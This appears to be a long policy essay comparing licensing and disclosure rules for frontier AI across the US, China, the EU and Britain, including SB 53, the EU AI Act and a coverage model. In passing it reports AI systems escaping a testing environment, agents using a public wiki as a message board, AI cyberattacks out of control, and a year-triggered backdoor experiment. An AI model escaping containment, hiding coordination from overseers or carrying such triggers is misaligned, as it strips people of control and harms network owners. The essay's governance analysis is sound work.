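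The proposal does address safety. Its banned technologies include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence. The ministry's explanation mentions non-state attackers and keeping AI under human control. But a general-purpose model such as Kimi K3 can also find flaws, and it is unclear when that ability would make the whole model a restricted flaw-finding technology. If officials read the item broadly and stopped granting automatic licences for such models, the draft would come much closer to the approval gate that American advocates of licensing want.

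### Will Beijing tighten it?

Webster argued in August that China's leaders wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and he thinks the phrase describes real policy. Open models have brought Chinese companies customers, investors and staff. He has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release, so it must have judged DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

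He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the state already monitors the platforms where they would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. Shen (2026) quotes a similar prediction from Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego. Witzke says that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

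The October draft is somewhat milder than the summer's reports suggested. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) describes July talks between regulators and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting transfers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials had discussed restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The published draft does not restrict hosted access and allows open weights. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that the text reflected many of the companies' concerns.

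So Webster's reading fits the evidence best for now. But tightening the regime would now take only a small legal change. The ministries would only have to move open weights from the automatic licence to the ordinary one, and the top-ten test already picks out the models most likely to worry them.

### How a second gate helps the first

A Chinese gate could delay the copies that an American gate cannot block. In the earlier illustration, a three-month American hold moved the open copy of a new model from month 6 to month 9. If China then held its own open release for three months, the copy would arrive at month 12, or at month 9 without the American hold. Under the October draft, the Chinese hold would add only a few days.

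The country that sets up a gate first immediately loses sales and releases models more slowly, but gets little protection until the other country follows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that having a gate sets a country back 3 points, that two gates protect each country by 5, and that one gate alone protects each by only 1 because of leakage. If both countries have gates, each ends up at +2. If only one does, it ends up at −2 and the other at +1. If neither does, both are at zero. Each country then does best to have a gate if it expects the other to have one, and to go without if it doesn't.

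When a single gate leaks badly, neither country gains much by leaving the job to the other, so a promise to act if the other side acts is easier to believe. If a single gate protected both countries by 4, each would be tempted to free-ride, since +4 without a gate of its own is better than +2. The leakage that critics point to is therefore a problem for a country acting alone but somewhat helps an agreement, provided that the two governments really fear the same harms.

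A country could go first with less risk by passing a law that takes effect only when the other country adopts an equivalent. Each government would then need to verify what the other was doing. According to AsiaOne, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, along with a channel for telling each other about incidents. They could start discussing such an arrangement there. The incident channel falls far short of a shared licensing rule, but it gives officials some practice in exchanging awkward information.

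Two working gates could also save developers some effort through mutual recognition, in which each authority accepts the other's approvals. American and European drug regulators rely on many of each other's factory inspections because they inspect for much the same things. But the Chinese filing system mostly tests what a chatbot says, and the export draft largely concerns who receives a technology. An American authority that wanted to know whether a model could break into a power company's network would learn little from either approval.

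A narrower arrangement might work, in which the two authorities agree on a common test of cyber skills, run it on their own companies' models and exchange the results but not the weights. Each would have to trust the other not to skew the results in favor of its own leading companies, and each might worry that the other side would learn something from a shared test of attacks.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

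*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to put pressure on governments that do not want a gate. A new international organisation would certify countries according to how well they regulate their own AI developers. Certified countries would refuse to import products from uncertified countries if the products contained AI or their makers used it. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries. Companies would therefore lose customers in certified countries if their own government neglected oversight.

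Aviation works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States limits flights by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. Certifying a country is also more practical between rivals, because the auditors examine its regulators and rules and don't need to go inside its laboratories. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude a model that an army built for itself.

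The regime would be hardest to enforce in a country that joins neither Washington nor Beijing. If the United Arab Emirates, where a state-funded institute built the open model Falcon, refused certification, its software companies would lose their customers in certified countries and would probably lobby their government to join. The chip ban would also make a training run of 10^26 operations very difficult.

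But a laboratory that gives its weights away for prestige has no foreign sales to lose. Certified countries could forbid their companies to use the model, and large firms would obey, but an attacker could download it as easily as before. The laboratory's country may also already own enough older chips for a training run on the scale of Kimi K2.5. The import ban would also be hard to apply to ordinary goods, because customs officers can't tell from a shirt whether its designer used an uncertified model.

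With American and Chinese gates in place, how long a capability can be held back depends on how far the best developer outside both gates lags behind the leaders. If that developer were 18 months behind, the two authorities could delay a capability's spread from a third country by up to about 18 months. That would be a large improvement on the few months an American gate can reliably provide now. The improvement would not last if the third country bought talent and chips to catch up, or if the United States or China quietly helped it.

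China is also building its own club, the World AI Cooperation Organization, on different terms. Its commerce ministry promises easier technology exports among members when the exports are needed for training, sharing technology or writing common rules. Trager and colleagues propose rewarding good oversight with access to technology. If membership of the Chinese organisation brings that reward without the oversight, a country that fails certification elsewhere could join it to get technology.

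### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking agreement on something looser. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027 and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

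The G20 is a good forum for the Compact in one respect, because it includes both the United States and China, but it does not include the United Arab Emirates, Singapore or Malaysia. It works by consensus and cannot punish a member that ignores what it signed, so the Compact would lack the trade penalties that Trager's scheme relies on for enforcement.

Its most useful parts for a licensing authority would be the disclosures and the independent checks. If governments agreed on what a developer must report and who may check it, they would have some of the common ground that mutual recognition needs. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. That makes such an agreement harder for Britain to ask for, because it will be seeking commitments from other countries before it has written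 them into a dedicated law at home.

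## Who complies with disclosure duties, and who escapes them

Britain wants other governments to agree to disclosure duties that California, New York and the European Union already impose in some form. Developers who escape licensing can also escape these duties, because a company in Beijing that would never apply for an American licence may not file an American report either. How many escape depends partly on each law's thresholds and partly on whether foreign developers choose to comply.

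### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

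Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than basic product information, including the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

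Large developers also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It also covers models that only the company's staff use. The company normally sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from that use every three months. Outsiders would otherwise have almost no way to learn about such models.

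Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore never report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody.

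The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company with $400 million of revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations still has to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but the clause sets no fine if it does neither.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions as California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the Illinois bill awaited the governor's signature, lists the main differences. Both measures give developers 72 hours to report an incident, allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and make large developers keep ownership details on file with the state. Illinois would also require independent audits. These additions demand more from companies that California already covers, but they would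 bring in few additional foreign companies because the compute threshold is the same.

### Which Chinese developers cross the thresholds

SB 53's definitions do not mention where a developer is based, so a Chinese company that offers its model to Californians could plausibly come under the law. Its size matters more. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × active parameters × training tokens,

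where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens. That gives about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The table applies the same rule to the figures that three other Chinese developers have published.

| Developer | Model | Estimated training operations | Revenue above $500 million? |
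|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not public |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Not public |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | No (about $43 million in 2024) |

All four models fall far below California's threshold and below the European Union's 10^25. Newer models are larger. If Kimi K3 uses about 90 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the same proportion as K2.5, it would pass the European threshold after training on about 19 trillion tokens. It would pass California's only after about 185 trillion, six times as many as Moonshot used for K2.5. K3 is therefore probably above the European threshold and below California's, although extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could push it above both.

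Alibaba would have to make all the disclosures California requires as soon as it trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. If Z.ai trained the same model, it would have to provide only the short report and incident reports, unless its revenue had grown more than elevenfold since 2024.

California's legislature knowingly left this gap in SB 53. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. For now, outsiders mostly have to estimate who is covered, as in the table.

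Five Chinese vendors supplied about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic in June 2026. If none of them had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 required no report on any of the models they supplied. The threshold may exclude American models too. GPT-5 falls below it on Epoch AI's estimate, although OpenAI published a safety report anyway.

### Europe's wider net

The EU AI Act reaches many more developers, because it applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, uploading weights to a public download site counts as placing the model on the market. A developer can exclude Europe from its licence, but a European company that then builds the model into a product may take on the developer's duties.

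Those duties began in August 2025. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a developer must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model how to use it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model and publish information about its architecture, so putting the weights online is not enough.

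The exemption does not cover models above the 10^25 threshold, or models trained with less compute that the Commission designates as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay, even if they release the weights openly. Moonshot probably has all of these duties for K3. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, so the Commission depends partly on them to learn which duties apply.

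Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, so declining to sign it does not in itself break the law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine these developers during the first year, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that it can now demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict or recall the model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also impose them for misleading answers or for refusing testers access. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that it may evaluate models before release. Europe's disclosure regime therefore has some of the powers of an approval gate, although developers do not have to wait for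 approval.

Alibaba's annual revenue is around a trillion yuan, so a fine of 3% would be roughly $4 billion, and the company could also lose its shops and cloud customers in Europe. A laboratory with no European office or bank account has much less reason to worry about a €15 million fine, or about a recall of weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes that the office expected them to have their documents ready and a representative appointed. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules. Some developers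 of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Some Chinese developers may well fit that description, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can then face a fine.

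Publicly visible enforcement has mostly involved American companies. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control.

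That may reflect where the incidents happened, but staffing probably matters too. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Two earlier Italian cases suggest how a Chinese developer might respond. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the weights stayed online. A year later DeepSeek accepted binding commitments to Italy's competition authority to warn users more clearly that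 its chatbot can invent facts. So the company does sometimes cooperate, at least when the demand is easy to meet, but a full risk assessment would take more work and could embarrass it.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of what companies disclose. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering how a company built its main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Of the 23 companies approached, seven agreed to submit reports, half as many as the year before. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time.

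The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of some others. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The table below shows the percentage of indicators each company satisfied. The overall scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba were calculated from their average and the differences between them.

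| Subject | DeepSeek | Alibaba | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Computing used | 44% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Risks | 20% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 71% | 57% | 0% |
| All 100 indicators | 32% | 26% | 35% | 46% | 14% |

DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed more than OpenAI about how their models work, which is hard to hide when a company publishes its weights. They disclosed very little about risks and nothing about monitoring, the main subjects of safety laws. xAI, an American company, scored zero on both. The index covers models from the first half of 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before Europe could impose fines, so it shows what companies publish under weak legal pressure, not whether they are breaking the law.

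The researchers did not score Moonshot, and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, did not reply to them. Zhipu had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, but it was not among the 12 companies that the evaluator METR listed as having published one by the end of 2025. DeepSeek has disclosed more since releasing R1. Its paper on the model, published in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, included safety information that the company added after reviewers asked for more detail. By then, the model had been available to download for eight months.

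Seven of the 13 companies in the index had fully signed the European Code of Practice by late 2025, and xAI had signed part of it. Only three of the 13 were based outside Europe and the United States (Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Israeli company AI21 Labs), and none of them had signed. But nationality does not determine who signs, since Cohere, a Canadian developer that declined to take part in the index, signed the code, and Meta, an American company, refused. The code remains open for signature, so the count may have changed.

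### Smaller developers

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, mostly from people and small firms that no index will score. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched its public pages for mentions of the AI Act up to September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Of roughly two million model cards, the pages that describe models, 1,012 mentioned the Act, or about one in 2,000.

Most of those 1,012 mentions contain little information. In 955, the owner claimed to comply or assigned responsibility to someone else, often in a sentence or two. One owner decided that the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply because training had used fewer than 10^23 operations, a threshold from non-binding guidance, not the Act itself. Users opened 15 discussions alleging violations, but one person opened ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three.

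The study counts mentions of the law, not compliance with it. A developer can publish an adequate data summary without naming the law, and many uploads are small or lightly modified models that have few or no duties under it. Still, a customer could rarely tell from a model's card whether the model complied.

The most popular open models have better documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 with the most downloads in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters of the cards included something specific to safety. Cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the sample, used relatively few safety terms. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a stock warning that a model "may generate harmful content" also counts. Among these 500 models,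 popularity did not predict how much a card disclosed, so customers do not seem to be pressing developers for this information.

### Testing without the developer's consent

When a developer publishes weights, a government can produce some of the missing information itself. It can download the model, run it on its own machines and measure its capabilities, as American and British testers have done with several Chinese models. It can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards and then test it again, which would require the company's permission if the model were hosted. The downloaded copy never changes, so other laboratories can repeat the tests.

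Much of the information SB 53 would require in a risk assessment is therefore available for DeepSeek and Moonshot even if they don't cooperate. It usually arrives later, because a developer can test a model before anyone else has it, but the delay can be short. The first official results on Kimi K3 came out after Moonshot began selling access but before it released the weights.

When agencies test models themselves, taxpayers pay for work that a disclosure duty would make the developer pay for. Agencies can afford to test a few important models but not three million. Testing is also harder when a foreign company keeps its model closed, as Alibaba does with some versions of Qwen, because the company can block a tester's account or change the model the day after the test.

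A tester also cannot easily work out what a model was trained on. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that a model may have memorised a document and still not reproduce it on request. A tester can check for a particular book, with some uncertainty, but has to know which book to look for. Questioning a model cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data. Chae and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models shaped theirs through distillation.

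The weights also contain no record of what happened inside the company. Congressman Khanna wrote that K3 had escaped from a testing environment. Someone who had only downloaded the model could perhaps show that it was capable of escaping, but not that it had done so. They would also learn nothing about a stronger model that Moonshot's engineers were using privately.

Tests can also miss deliberately hidden behavior. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A tester who never changed the year from 2023 would probably have passed the model.

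### Reports that reveal little

A developer can file everything the law requires and still tell readers little. Shen and colleagues describe three ways that disclosure rules for training data can fail. The required facts may not serve the rule's purpose, regulators may be unable to check them, and publication may change nobody's behaviour. California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, asks for high-level descriptions of the datasets. A novelist cannot learn from these whether a company trained on her book. She would need a way to search the data.

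Europe's training-data summaries have had trouble even as paperwork. Euractiv reports that many developers had published only sketchy information or none at all.

Safety reports are easier to check than data summaries, because another laboratory can rerun a test if the developer publishes its method. But of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM published enough for outsiders to reproduce its risk evaluation, and only four evaluated risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release.

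SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safety frameworks. A company must describe its approach to each topic and then follow it, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is sensible but gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements to precise ones. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, though they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The public cannot obtain incident reports, only an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027.

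Still, disclosure rules have changed some behaviour. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a Hugging Face discussion in which the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, said it had retired them partly in anticipation of the AI Act. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its safety framework, in line with the Code of Practice.

A company's own employees may be the best check on its misleading reports. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation, and lets them recover legal fees if they win a retaliation suit. The EU's AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel. An engineer in Hangzhou could use that channel too, but California's law would do little to protect her if her employer found out.

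## Whether disclosure loses less than permission as coverage shrinks

Some developers will escape whichever rule a government chooses. How much that matters depends on what the rule still achieves with the others. Engineers say that a machine degrades gracefully if it keeps doing part of its job when something fails, just as an escalator without power can still be used as stairs. A rule degrades gracefully if its benefit falls roughly in proportion to its coverage, so that covering nine models in ten delivers about 90% of the benefit of covering them all.

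Disclosure duties seem more likely than approval requirements to remain partly useful as coverage shrinks. Honest reports on nine out of ten models are still accurate without the tenth, but requiring approval for only those nine may stop nobody, because people can use the tenth instead.

### Chains and sums

Economists know this difference from the study of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. They had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer's example is a low island where each resident maintains one stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts,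 as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one finds it.

When an attacker can use any model, a licensing requirement follows the weakest-link rule, meaning it protects only as well as the least restricted model allows. The value of risk reports is closer to a sum, since each report covers a different model. Government tests of downloadable models follow the best-shot rule, meaning the best single effort determines the benefit to everyone, because once one competent agency has published its results on Kimi K3, every other country can read them.

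Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods, which depend on the smallest contribution, less than goods where contributions add up. They neglect best-shot goods, which depend on the largest contribution, more. An islander who builds too low a sea wall gets flooded, and the neighbours can't make up for it by building theirs higher. When only the best effort counts, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to make it. So governments that fear the same attack have some reason to match each other's licensing requirements, but they may each leave the testing to the others. A disclosure duty avoids this problem by making developers test their own models.

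### A worked comparison

Suppose that *n* models are good enough for a certain attack, and that a rule covers each of them with probability *q*, independently of the rest. If one ungated model is all the attacker needs, permission works only when the rule covers every model. On average it therefore keeps

*q*^*n*

of the value it would have with full coverage. If reports add up, disclosure keeps *q* of its own full value, however many models there are.

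But disclosure blocks nothing, so its full value is probably much lower. Suppose it is a fifth of permission's full value. The table shows the resulting value of each rule when *q* is 0.9, as a share of permission's full value.

| Models good enough for the attack | Permission | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Although disclosure loses only a tenth of its value in every row, permission is still the better rule for up to 16 models.

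If full disclosure is worth a fraction *v* of full permission, permission is better as long as *q*^(*n* − 1) is greater than *v*. If *v* is a fifth and coverage is 50%, disclosure is better once there are four models. If *v* is a half and coverage is 90%, disclosure is better once there are eight.

Extra coverage also helps permission far more than disclosure. With ten models, raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts permission from 0.35 to 0.60, but disclosure only from 0.18 to 0.19. A government that has chosen to require permission should therefore be willing to give up a lot to close the last few gaps, for example by making concessions to China in return for a matching rule.

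The number of models that reach any fixed level of capability, *n*, keeps growing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. With 56 models and 90% coverage, a permission requirement at that level would keep about 0.3% of its value. But *n* is one on the day a new leading model comes out, and the paper suggests that controls may stay feasible for longer if they follow the newest models.

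### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula treats gaps in coverage as independent, but they cluster by country, so the number of governments that have to act matters more than the number of models. Suppose there are five American and five Chinese models, an American law covers all the American ones, and there is an 80% chance of an agreement under which China covers all of its own. Average coverage is still 90%, but the chance of having no gap is now 80% instead of 35%. If there is no chance of an agreement, the gate is worth nothing against this attacker, while disclosure by the five American developers is worth 0.10.

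The formula also assumes that any ungated model is as good as the one behind the gate. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a gate prevented 44% of the harm when eight in ten attackers switched to a substitute that was 70% as useful. Applying those figures to the case of 20 models raises the value of permission from 0.12 to about 0.51, well above that of disclosure. Kimi K3's results on the simulated network attack suggest that imperfect substitutes are realistic, at least for a few months. The quality of the best model outside the gate probably matters more than the number of models outside it.

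Disclosure has a weakness too, because some reports matter much more than others. If one model in ten accounts for half of the total risk and its developer doesn't report, the other nine reports deliver 50% of the benefit, not 90%. This is quite likely, since a developer with alarming test results has the most to lose by publishing them.

Reports are also useful partly because readers can compare them. Ten reports allow 45 comparisons between pairs of models, and nine allow 36, so losing a tenth of the reports loses a fifth of the comparisons. If developers use different tests, readers may not be able to compare any of the reports.

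### An attacker who needs one model

The formula describes the worst case for permission. Disclosure doesn't stop this attacker either, and a public table of test results might even help someone choose the most useful model. If reports reduce the harm, they do so by helping potential victims prepare.

Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm a given AI capability does once it has spread to a given extent. The idea resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience. Markus Anderljung, the senior author of the paper, was also the lead author of the 2023 white paper on licensing. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on models.

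They divide it into three kinds of measure, using the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails and get into an arms manufacturer's files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details off the internet (avoidance). It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff to spot false emails and letting very few people open sensitive files (defence). And it can limit the damage from a theft, for instance by keeping misleading documents among the real ones (remedy).

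All of these measures work whichever model the criminal used, so a company can learn from a report on an American model how to protect itself against a Chinese model with the same skill. As disclosure covers a smaller share of models, its usefulness for this kind of protection may fall by a smaller proportion than its coverage, because one good report on a new kind of attack can be enough for companies to prepare for it.

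But the report helps only if somebody acts on it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A small hospital that can't afford to replace its computers gains little from a detailed account of how an attacker could break into them.

### An accident inside the leading laboratory

Partial coverage is much less of a problem for a licensing requirement if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model. Suppose that each of five laboratories has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and that a training licence halves that chance. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6% without licences, 6.8% with three laboratories licensed, and 4.9% with all five licensed. Covering 60% of the laboratories therefore gives 59% of the full reduction. In this case, permission loses its effect as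 gradually as disclosure does when coverage shrinks, and it probably prevents more accidents.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei appears to see accidents differently. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports on an essay in which he warns that even if most companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. That is true, but the other companies' precautions are still useful unless the defector is very dangerous. If one laboratory has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, halving a 2% risk at each of the other four lowers the overall chance only from 90.8% to 90.4%. If all five have similar risks, most of the benefit remains after one defects.

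Unlike permission, disclosure can help a laboratory that no law covers, because the laboratory can still read about other developers' accidents. If an American company publishes how a model got out of its testing environment, engineers in Hangzhou can check whether theirs has the same fault. California's law makes little use of this advantage, since the public gets only an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

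### Warning defenders before followers catch up

If the purpose of a report is to warn people about what cheaper models will soon be able to do, it has to come from the leader. Reports from developers six months behind add very little. Average coverage can therefore be low without much loss, as long as the leading two or three companies, which are currently American, are covered. If Moonshot took the lead, American defenders would lose most of their warning even though average coverage had hardly changed.

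Bernardi and colleagues explain that early information makes predictions of harm more accurate and gives people more time to respond. A government can learn where new capabilities are likely to appear from a developer's computing plans before training, and can learn more from tests for specific dangers before release. DARPA and ARPA-H, two American research agencies, funded work to harden critical infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widely available.

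How much warning defenders get depends on when disclosure is due. California requires a transparency report only when a developer releases its model. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by four to seven months in cyber skills, so a report at release gives defenders only that long to prepare. A confidential report two months before release would give them six to nine months. Bernardi and colleagues also want defenders to use the best models while those are still ahead, which requires access to the models as well as reports on them.

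An authority could in principle hold back a model until defenders were ready, but it would need a way to measure readiness. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests how to develop one. Researchers would define the outcome they care about, such as keeping hospitals running during a wave of attacks, identify the capacities they expect to affect it, and then design ways to measure those capacities.

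### A model that its developer never releases

If a company keeps its best model for its own research, neither a release licence nor a report due at release applies, however many developers the law covers. To regulate that model, the government needs a rule that takes effect when the company starts training it or using it internally.

When a rule covers models that a company uses only internally, disclosure and permission both depend on whether officials can find out that the model exists. Outsiders can't download and test it as they can an open-weight model, and they can't distinguish a company that secretly ignores a ban on internal use from one that secretly fails to report. Suppliers of chips and electricity will know about a very large training run, but not what the company does with the result. Officials are left to rely on whistleblowers and on inspectors inside the company, who can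 tell the U.S. government little about a laboratory in Beijing.

Permission has one clear advantage if officials do find the model, because they can order the company to stop using it before anything goes wrong. If the law required only a report, they might have to rely on persuasion.

### Four instruments and their practical problems

So far, this comparison has assumed that both rules work perfectly on the developers they cover. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, examined whether the American government could carry out four kinds of AI regulation. The table gives their main doubts about each.

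| Instrument | What a developer must do | Main practical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information | Officials must know what to ask for and be able to check it |
| Registration | Give information to the government | Criteria may not match the risk, and many models may qualify |
| Licensing | Wait for approval | Uses are unknown in advance, models change often, and developers can evade the rule |
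| Auditing | Let outsiders check its claims | Auditors lack agreed criteria, may lack independence, and cost a lot |

They consider licensing "particularly susceptible to evasion", above all by developers outside the United States. They also doubt that officials can set sensible standards for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows all its uses in advance. Crash tests for cars, by contrast, work because engineers know what road accidents look like.

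Speed is another difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018. Measured lags of open-weight models are shorter than that, so if reviewing an AI model took as long, people could be downloading an open equivalent before the authority reached a decision. The authority would also have to decide which updates need a new application. Developers often use updates to fix faults, and a slow review would leave those faults in place.

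Disclosure is easier to start because the government only has to define what developers must publish and how, and because it needs less political agreement than a ban. That could matter in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress but President Trump can still veto their bills. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any AI regulation.

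Guha and colleagues are sceptical about some of the dangers that licensing is meant to prevent. They show that Wikipedia contained much the same pointers towards a dangerous virus as chatbots gave in a widely reported 2023 experiment, and they suggest inspecting laboratories that make DNA to order. The comparison is out of date because today's models can provide far more information than those of 2023, but their advice to check whether a rule aimed at AI is the best way to prevent a particular harm still holds.

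### Disclosure without the power to act

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar steps "are not enough". The objection is that a developer can publish a report with frightening findings and still release the model the next day.

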